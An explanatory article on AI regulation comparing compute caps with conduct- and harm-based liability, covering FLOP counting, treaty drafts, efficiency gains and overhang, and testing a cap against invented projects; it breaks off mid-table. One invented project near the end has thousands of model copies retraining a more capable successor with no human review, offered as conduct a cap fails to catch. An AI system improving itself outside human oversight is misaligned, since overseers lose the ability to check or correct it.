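# Compute caps compared with activity-targeted liability in AI regulation

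## What compute caps and activity-targeted penalties are

Compute caps and activity-targeted penalties are two legal means of stopping dangerous AI development while allowing the rest to continue, including translation tools, weather models and most of what AI companies do. A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may put into a project, whatever the project is for, because the dangerous work needs a lot of it. An activity-targeted penalty punishes people for doing a kind of work that the law describes, or for the harm that results from it.

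American legislators have both options before them in late 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental work, and to pause advanced AI development in the meantime. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as coming amid "industry and government calls for a pause". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) named Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the lab heads at odds with President Trump, who has resisted more government oversight.

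### Compute and what it buys

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems. The word can also mean the chips themselves, but a compute cap usually limits the amount of calculation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Statutes write these large totals as powers of ten; 10²⁵ is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

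FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP total to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP at that rate, a developer would need some 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year. In practice it would need more, because chips in large clusters rarely run at their full rated speed.

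A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using large amounts of data to improve the model's predictions. The main stage, pre-training, builds general abilities, and later stages such as fine-tuning adapt the model for particular uses. Inference means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service gives so many answers that their total compute can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A cap that covers only training may therefore exclude most of the compute a system uses over its lifetime.

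Compute interests lawmakers because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. As compute, data and the number of parameters grow together, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and developers have bet heavily on them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

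A model's practical abilities follow the curve less closely. During the development of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking and that the underlying improvement is gradual. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute over time. A FLOP count therefore indicates roughly how capable a model will be, but it is a poor guide to which abilities the model will have.

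### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which legal duties begin, such as reporting or testing. In an imagined statute it might read:

> A person who trains an AI system with more than 10²⁶ FLOP shall notify the Department and submit the system for testing.

A compute cap is a quantity that nobody may exceed:

> No person shall use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train an AI system.

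A developer planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to file forms under the first sentence and cancel the project under the second.

The same compute figure can appear in different kinds of rule. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold above which a provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill uses the same figure as a temporary cap. It would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above that level until the new federal department had its staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

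A harsh penalty does not turn a threshold into a cap either. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 Senate bill that would put systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations into a federal testing programme and fine developers that failed to comply at least $1 million a day. The fine would be for failing to meet the programme's duties, not for training above the threshold.

Arguments about caps often borrow from the literature on compute thresholds, which causes problems on both sides. Heim and Koessler defend a threshold as an easy initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They hold that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures the law ultimately requires, though they allow precautionary measures based on compute if regulators can later remove unnecessary ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that training compute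 is an even worse guide to a model's risk than its capabilities, which are already an imperfect one, and that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A permanent cap is a high-stakes decision based only on compute, so citing these two papers in support of one misreads them.

Some criticisms of compute thresholds also apply to caps, but others do not. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* presents thresholds as a case of governments imposing a simple measure on a complicated reality in order to administer it. This criticism applies more strongly to caps, because a cap prevents harmless projects that a threshold would only delay by some weeks of paperwork. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do, partly because tools such as web search add to a model's abilities once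 it is in use. This concern also applies to both kinds of rule, though Epoch AI adds that compute-based policies keep advantages that many alternatives lack. An objection that filing a notice makes nobody safer would be fair against a threshold that only requires reporting, but it would not apply to a cap.

The case for a compute cap starts from the fact that dangerous AI work requires large amounts of compute. The website Keep the Future Human argues that massive computation is the only known way to make powerful and general AI, and that it is so difficult and expensive that "there is a sense in which not doing them is easy". Heim and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, officials can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, and very few companies can make them. It is much harder to keep anyone from an algorithm or a dataset. Even so, they call compute governance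 "often a blunt tool" that acts far upstream of the harm, and they would reserve its controlling forms for risks that justify intervention in advance.

### Penalties for conduct and payment for harm

An activity-targeted regime is law that names a kind of conduct and attaches penalties to it or to the harm it causes. Suppose the legislature fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their more capable successors, in the full form without human involvement. It could write:

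> No person shall operate an AI system that develops a more capable successor without human involvement.

Activity-targeted penalties apply regardless of a project's size. A small laboratory would break the law if it carried out the prohibited activity, while a company that used 10²⁷ FLOP to forecast the weather would not.

A conduct penalty is a fine, prison term or closure that the law imposes for a prohibited act itself, whether or not harm follows. Under drink-driving laws, for example, a driver over the alcohol limit faces punishment at a police checkpoint even if he has hit nobody. The September bill's permanent ban on superintelligence works the same way. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, for companies, the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. It would punish attempts to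 break the ban or get round it. The House version also contains the temporary cap at 10²⁵, so it uses both instruments.

Harm-based liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. A clause of this kind forbids nothing in advance:

> A developer whose AI system causes death, injury or damage to property shall compensate those who suffer it.

Most law of this sort is tort law, which gives injured people a remedy against whoever injured them. Posner (2010) compares it with regulation by public agencies in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*. A legislature that chooses liability still has to decide how much that liability should depend on the care the developer took.

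Under negligence, liability depends on a failure to take reasonable care. A common example, used in a legal analysis on FindLaw, is the speed of a car. A statute doesn't have to set the reasonable speed in advance. After a crash, a judge or jury decides what speed was reasonable in the circumstances, and the driver pays damages if he was going faster. The judge or jury can get that speed wrong, making a careful driver pay or letting a careless one avoid liability.

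Strict liability makes a person liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. In much of the United States, a demolition firm that sets off explosives in a town must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall even if it followed every precaution in the manual. The choice between strict liability and negligence, which depends on whether the person took reasonable care, could matter a great deal for AI because courts have little settled practice so far for judging what a careful developer does.

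Compute can matter in a liability case even where no cap exists. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court might treat the amount of compute used for a model as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable, which is often part of proving negligence. The FLOP count would then be one piece of evidence among others, and the developer could respond to it.

These instruments also differ in timing. Harm-based liability applies after an injury, while a conduct penalty can apply as soon as the prohibited work has begun, before anyone is injured. A cap can stop a project at the planning stage, since a developer can estimate its training compute before the run starts. Heim and colleagues observe that regulation typically penalises undesirable behaviour after it occurs, and they think this suits many problems with AI, particularly misuse. They make an exception for harm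 too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

A compute cap also needs penalties to be enforceable. A developer that exceeds a cap might face the same fine or prison term as one that breaks a ban on recursive self-improvement. The prosecutor would have to prove how much compute the first developer used, but what kind of work the second one did.

### Speed limits and dangerous driving

Drivers have lived under both kinds of rule for about a century. In 1901, Connecticut became the first American state to set a maximum speed, 8 miles an hour in cities, according to a history of speed regulation from the National Academies. The Uniform Vehicle Code of 1926, a model for state traffic laws, included a basic rule requiring motorists to drive at a reasonable and prudent speed.

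A modern speed limit of 30 miles an hour is easy to understand, and a driver can check the dial. But an alert driver doing 38 on a dry, straight, empty road at four in the morning breaks the limit and endangers hardly anyone. This is over-inclusion, where a rule covers conduct its makers did not mean to stop. A driver doing 28 in fog outside a school at closing time, while reading a message on his phone, is within the limit. This is under-inclusion, where a rule fails to cover conduct its makers did mean to stop.

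The British offence of dangerous driving works differently from the limit. Under Section 2A of the Road Traffic Act 1988, *Meaning of dangerous driving*, the driving must fall far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and the danger must be obvious to such a driver. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, danger here means danger of injury to a person or of serious damage to property. A prosecutor could charge the man with the phone with this offence but would have no reason to charge the one on the empty road.

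That better fit makes the offence harder to apply. No instrument measures "far below", two juries may judge the same driving differently, and the evidence has to cover the road, the weather and the traffic as well as the speed. A badly worded offence can also cover too much or too little, as a speed limit can, but the speed limit's errors are easy to foresee.

Heim and Koessler write that a low compute threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive. The same holds for a compute cap, as it does for a speed limit, so moving the number to reduce one error tends to increase the other. Heim and colleagues give a case where no single number works well. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A cap low enough to stop a dangerous specialised model trained with that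 much compute would also stop every harmless model that used as much.

The comparison with driving has two limits. A cap on FLOP restricts total computation, which corresponds to the distance a car travels rather than its speed, so a developer with slow chips can reach the same total as a rival with fast ones by training for longer. Also, a faster car hits harder whoever is driving it, but the danger of a large training run depends on what the model learns to do.

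## Writing and updating a compute cap

The one-line cap described earlier, which forbids anyone to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train an AI system, doesn't settle most of the questions a developer's lawyers would ask, such as whether a failed attempt counts, whether fine-tuning an old model counts, and whether the number will be the same in three years. Detailed proposals differ widely on these points, so a legislator who copies the number from one and the definitions from another could end up with a much looser or tighter rule than either.

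### What to count

Most proposals count the compute in a single training run, so the law has to define a run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. It defines a run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, large searches for good training settings, and reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying things and receiving a score. The treaty sets a separate, lower limit on post-training, meaning any training after a model's main run. Without that limit, a developer could use a whole new run's worth of compute to improve a model from before the ban.

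A compute cap needs to specify what counts as an operation, because chips can calculate with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers and work faster with fewer bits. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presents a treaty he worked on with Akash Wasil that defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so on a literal reading the treaty would not count that training. Scher and colleagues count operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever total is higher, which removes most of the gain from switching formats.

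In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre counts toward a model's total every computation that could have changed what the model produces, back to the point where a human made a significant change. Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses 3 × 10²⁶ to train a smaller model on the large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Each run is below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but the small model's total includes both runs, so at 1.1 × 10²⁷ it exceeds the cap. He excludes trials that people discard on their own judgement, so a developer that trains ten versions and discards nine this way reports the compute for only one.

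Developers use most of their research compute on experiments and discarded trials. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of R&D compute, which is all the compute a developer uses for research, including those runs. He argues that most progress in algorithms comes from the other 90%. Under a cap on single runs, a company could legally carry out thousands of small experiments and find a way to get more from the compute it is allowed. He would therefore cap the R&D compute each company may use in a year.

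The one-tenth figure goes back to press reports about a single company. In 2024, journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. According to the documents, the year's spending was $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure and got a total of $5 billion for R&D. It then estimated that OpenAI had spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released.

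Most of that $500 million depends on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost by assuming a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining all the low estimates gives about $130 million, and combining all the high ones gives about $1.2 billion, so GPT-4.5 alone could account for 3% to 24% of the R&D total. Both extremes are unlikely, but the one-tenth figure is still the middle of a wide range.

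Data from two Chinese companies has since given the estimate some support. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimate that final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from its video models.

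These are shares of spending, but a cap would count FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the same money buys fewer operations. If experiments used chips half as efficiently as final runs do, a final run that took 10% of spending would account for about 18% of FLOP. Anyone writing a statute would therefore be safer describing the final run's share as "a minority" than as "a tenth".

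Anthropic disclosed this month that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at least two-thirds going to training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing doesn't separate final training runs from experiments. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which makes an R&D cap hard to apply. The same chips may serve customers in the morning and run experiments at night, so someone has to determine how many hours count as R&D.

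Calero counts compute as R&D if the company controls it and the results benefit its research in some way, so failed runs and the generation of artificial training data both count. As a rough check, an official could subtract the compute that serves customers from all the compute the company owns. He admits that a company might label research as customer service, or split itself into several companies, each with its own cap. He also thinks company caps may not be enough, because laboratories learn from each other's published work, and that the caps would hold back only the leaders while others caught up.

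Neither a run cap nor an R&D cap restricts what a company does with a finished model, so Aguirre adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a developer may run one. He defines the rate as the compute that goes into the next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model running steadily, he says, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit equals about 100,000 of them at full rated speed. Because the definition measures the whole cluster, it would treat a harmless chatbot serving a million separate users on such a cluster as a single, very powerful system. A drafter who adopted the limit would have to decide whether such a service is one system or many.

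The remaining option is to restrict data centres. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, proposed in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. The bill covers a site with more than 20 megawatts of power capacity if its equipment can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling. It also covers any site where companies develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define.

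The moratorium would continue until Congress passed laws providing for federal approval of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and protection against higher electricity bills and environmental damage from new sites. Those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

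A power limit is easy to check, but it only loosely restricts training. An H100 with its share of cooling and networking needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts supports about 14,000 of them. At a realistic working speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about seven months. Existing larger sites could keep training as before, because the bill freezes construction but doesn't limit use. The limit would also affect far more than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI judges that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and Calero objects that a data-centre moratorium restricts everyday use as much as research.

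Scher and colleagues would require anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. The rule would cover existing chips as well as new ones. It is meant to back up their draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, which 16 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to reach.

### From model size to FLOP and days

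Someone choosing a cap needs to know which models it would allow. A standard rule of thumb for language models is:

> Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than an English word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be legal under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but not 10²⁵.

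Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the MIRI draft's figure of 3 × 10²⁴. With all 671 billion, it gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate artificial training data and the practice answers a model produces during reinforcement learning. A statute should therefore define the count directly and use the formula only as a check.

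The time a run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and how much of that speed the developer manages to use:

> Seconds = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a rated speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At full speed, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in just under 12 days. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes 40% utilisation, which would extend the run to 29 days. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main training of the Chinese models, which were trained on a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates, the same run would take 33 to 78 days.

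At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 70 million chip-hours. That costs between $105 million and $210 million at the rental prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, which gives an idea of who could afford to break a cap of 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁴ costs only $1 million to $2 million, and the same cluster finishes it in seven hours. Monthly inspections would not help enforce a cap that low, and Scher and colleagues want on-site inspectors to approve any sizeable run before it starts.

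### Where to set the number

The proposals differ in level as well as in what they count.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it forbids | Lesser duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Compute to develop a system | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Safeguards above 10²¹ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | A training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³ | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human | All compute behind a model; speed of running it | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
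| Calero | A company's yearly R&D compute; single runs | No figures | Rising tax below the R&D cap |
| Sanders | A site's power and cooling, or AI use "at scale" | Building or upgrading, at sites above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Quarterly government reports on every site |

The highest cap on training compute is a thousand times the lowest, mainly because the drafters want to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming any more capable. They say nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a level at which existing methods had looked safe and left a margin for better methods. Their cap is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and by their count 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably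 predict those abilities before training.

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes a compute cap only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He chose 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 because no existing system had used that much compute, so the cap would not have taken away anything people already had. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit is quite low, and he relies on liability and safety regulation to prevent such AI.

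It is hard to say whether 10²⁷ FLOP is still above current practice, because there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the 2026 frontier models whose developers keep the details private. If we apply the formula above to Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's cluster, at 40% utilisation, the results suggest that OpenAI used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Two years of growth at that rate would bring the figure to between 3 × 10²⁷ and 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well over Aguirre's cap.

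That extrapolation may be badly off, though. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI describes as a break from the company's habit of increasing compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation. To set a cap just above the compute developers now use, a legislature would first have to make them report their compute totals, as Aguirre also proposes.

A level set for one kind of cap can't simply be reused for another. Calero gives no level for his R&D cap, but OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a rough idea of the scale. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 billion buys 2.5 billion hours, which at 20% utilisation comes to about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year. If Congress had applied the familiar 10²⁶ FLOP to yearly R&D compute, OpenAI would have used up its allowance before the end of January. The level would also have gone out of date quickly, because OpenAI has committed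 to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Calero keeps a cap on single runs as a backstop, because a company under an R&D cap alone could put its entire allowance into one run. A run of that size is also harder to disguise as something else. He would let a company raise its R&D allowance by getting a safety case approved, which is a documented argument that it can manage the faster progress.

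What a cap prohibits can matter as much as its level. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues both set the limit at 10²⁴. Miotti's treaty requires states to ban the development, deployment, possession and use of systems above that limit, so people would have to switch off models they already rely on. The MIRI draft bans only new training above the limit and lets existing models stay in service. It therefore also needs its post-training limit of 10²³, because developers have already released many large models that anyone can download and modify.

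Scher and colleagues also let a technical body authorise runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. This turns part of the cap into a licensing system in which somebody has to judge what each project is for.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. As it improves, a cap that stays at 10²⁶ FLOP allows more capable models every year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a model that needs compute *C* today will need *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

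Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of two to six times a year. Scher and colleagues use three times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. The gains ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about ten, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable and has little data for it. The table shows how much compute a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need in later years at each rate.

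| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations will be nine times too high after two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the cap will be 36 times too high. A legislature that takes two years to amend a statute would leave an outdated cap in force in the meantime.

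Some evidence suggests that the usual estimates exaggerate the drift. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) revisits an earlier finding that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. It estimates a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.3 times a year, and finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they may have been only 20-fold over the decade. If better algorithms help mainly in large runs, a cap that keeps runs small also slows the drift. But even the lowest cap in these proposals is a hundred million times larger than those small runs, so a drafter can't count on a cap to slow the drift much.

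The same paper finds that the gains were uneven. The switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which language models use today, accounts for 72% of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale. Scher and colleagues cite a much smaller estimate for the transformer, a factor of 7.2, but even that equals nearly two years of average progress in one step. A cap that falls by a fixed amount each year would be too strict for a while and then, after such a discovery, far too loose.

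Suppose the statute nevertheless divides the cap by three automatically every year. If algorithmic efficiency actually improves sixfold a year, the models the cap allows become more capable, and after two years developers have four times the effective compute they started with. If efficiency only doubles each year, the rule tightens, and after two years they have less than half. An automatic formula is still better than a fixed number if the estimated gain is roughly right, but someone needs the power to correct it.

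Miotti's treaty gives the power to update its compute thresholds to a conference of states, which would meet in Geneva at least once a year until a new international agency took over. The text states that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, but at the high end of the estimates, efficiency could improve sixfold between meetings. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could respond to a discovery by changing a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could still stop a change it disliked.

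Repeatedly lowering the cap also has a physical limit. If the compute needed for a project falls by a factor of three each year, one that takes 16 H100s today will run on a single H100 in about two and a half years. If it falls by a factor of six, that will take about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They conclude that a lasting compute cap needs restrictions on research into better algorithms, which is a rule about an activity. Aguirre comes close to conceding the same point. He cites a study in which image-recognition systems needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance, and says a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable AI systems improved at that rate.

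### Overhang and the case for a rising cap

Lowering a compute cap to offset improvements in algorithms makes the cap harder to lift later. While the cap limits developers, chips keep getting better, companies keep buying them, and researchers keep finding better methods. This accumulated progress is called an overhang, and developers can use all of it at once when the cap ends.

A rough calculation shows how large the jump in compute can be when a cap is lifted. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ lasts two years, and that without it the largest runs would have grown fivefold a year, to 2.5 × 10²⁷. If the cap stays fixed, developers can still use better algorithms as they arrive, and lifting the cap allows a 25-fold jump in compute. If the regulator divides the cap by three each year to hold abilities steady, the cap ends at 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the jump is 225-fold. Lowering the cap therefore prevents nearly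 all the gradual progress and delays it until the cap is lifted, when it can happen all at once.

Calero argues that a large overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce while the cap is in place. As the forbidden level becomes cheaper to reach, more companies and countries can reach it, and the reward for breaking the cap grows. A regulator then has to either let developers advance faster or restrict the chip factories and research that add to the overhang, and those restrictions would be very costly.

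He uses this to argue against short pauses, such as the six-month pause on training that an open letter called for in 2023. His argument depends on what he calls a critical window, a range of AI capabilities that are not yet dangerous but are close enough to the dangerous ones that safety work is most useful. Researchers in the window can run experiments on something like the real problem, with better AI to help them. He says a slowdown should add time in the window. A pause that ends before AI reaches the window only delays its arrival there. If the rebound from the overhang then falls inside the window, the pause leaves slightly less useful time than no pause would have.

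Suppose the window covers a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is the compute used in training runs multiplied by efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and AI passes through the window in about ten months. Pausing for six months before the window leaves the passage at ten months, or shortens it if growth rebounds. If the law lets the cap double each year during the window, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the passage takes about fifteen months. A fixed cap would stretch it to about 25 months but create a larger overhang. Calero prefers a rising cap because it relieves some of the pressure along the way and lets developers move on once researchers have learned what they can from models of a given strength.

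Calero's curves illustrate an argument and aren't fitted to data. He acknowledges that a five-year cap could reduce demand for chips and so slow hardware improvement, leaving less of an overhang than a simple projection suggests. The Anthropic filing gives some reason to doubt this. According to the filing, customers want more than the company's available compute can serve, so a company under a training cap would have good reason to keep buying chips, and it could move them back to training when the cap ended.

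The harder problem is knowing where the window is. Calero accepts that people may be in it without realising. He allows that a full pause could be right if harm arrives suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes longer than any slowdown can provide. Scher and colleagues think this roughly describes the actual situation. In their view, nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and once someone has trained a model that has them, governments must control how AI is run as well as how it is trained, which requires more invasive measures. They want to stop well short of that point and wait, possibly for decades, until researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems of controlling AI.

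Calero's argument is strong against a pause that ends on a set date before the dangerous period begins. It has much less force against a halt that lasts until the danger has passed, provided governments can enforce one for that long. On either view, a drafter who writes a temporary cap should also write down how it ends. The temporary cap in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill ends once the new department is ready, which could mean that the whole overhang comes loose in a week. A further clause could spread it out:

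> After the Department's safety rules take effect, the limit shall rise by no more than a factor of two in any twelve months, and the Department may suspend an increase if tests show a dangerous capability.

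## Checking which projects a compute cap catches and misses

A drafter can test a cap before a vote by inventing projects and applying the text to each. The five projects below test the one-line cap that forbids anyone to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train an AI system. Suppose the drafter wants to ban only general AI that could cause mass harm and lacks adequate safeguards, and AI systems that develop more capable successors without human involvement.

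### Five invented projects

A company trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It guards the model's parameters against theft, pays outside experts to look for dangerous abilities during training, and has agreed in writing to stop if they find any. The cap prohibits the project, which is an error if the drafter considers present-day testing and security adequate. Scher and colleagues consider them inadequate and want to halt all such training, so a drafter who agrees with them would want this project prohibited.

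Suppose a weather agency trains a climate model on satellite records with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap would also prohibit this model, even though it can't write code or hold a conversation. A scientific model this large would be unusual today. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) shows that notable models in biology and vision have tended to need far less compute than language models. One of its examples, the protein model xTrimoPGLM, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far below a cap of 10²⁶, but about 60% of the 10²⁴ cap that two of the treaty drafts propose.

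A university group repeats a frontier training run at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with material on pathogens removed from the data, to find out whether the resulting model is worse at helping to make a weapon but still good at everything else. The drafter would want this research done, but the cap prohibits it. The drafter would also want tight security, because the experiment produces a large general model that someone could steal.

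A start-up collects millions of answers from a model that another company trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the cap took effect. It uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller model on those answers, without training it to refuse dangerous requests. The resulting model can plan attacks on power grids. The cap allows this because the training run used a twenty-fifth of the limit. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the same workaround under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but notes that it may fail there because the AI Act, unlike a plain cap, also lets officials classify a model by its benchmark results.

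Aguirre's counting rule, which adds the compute used to train the original model, would bring the start-up's total to 3.04 × 10²⁶ and make the project illegal. The rule would also outlaw a harmless translation app that learned from the same model.

In the last project, a company runs 5,000 copies of a model that it trained last year with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The copies propose changes, write the code, run small experiments and retrain the model into a more capable one, and no human reviews any of it. The retraining and experiments together take 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap allows this project, even though it is exactly what the drafter set out to stop.

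Counting the inference would not change the result. If each copy uses 100 billion parameters and produces 100 tokens a second for 90 days, the 5,000 copies together use about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding the compute for the new training and the original model brings the total to roughly 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the cap.

Nobody has announced a laboratory like this one, though parts of it exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's models went from writing short snippets that people pasted into text editors to writing and editing entire files on their own. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says it is less well understood how much this would speed up AI development.

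| Project | Training compute | Result under the cap | What the drafter wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful general model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited | Allowed, if its safeguards are adequate |
| Climate model | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Safety experiment | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited | Allowed, with tight security |
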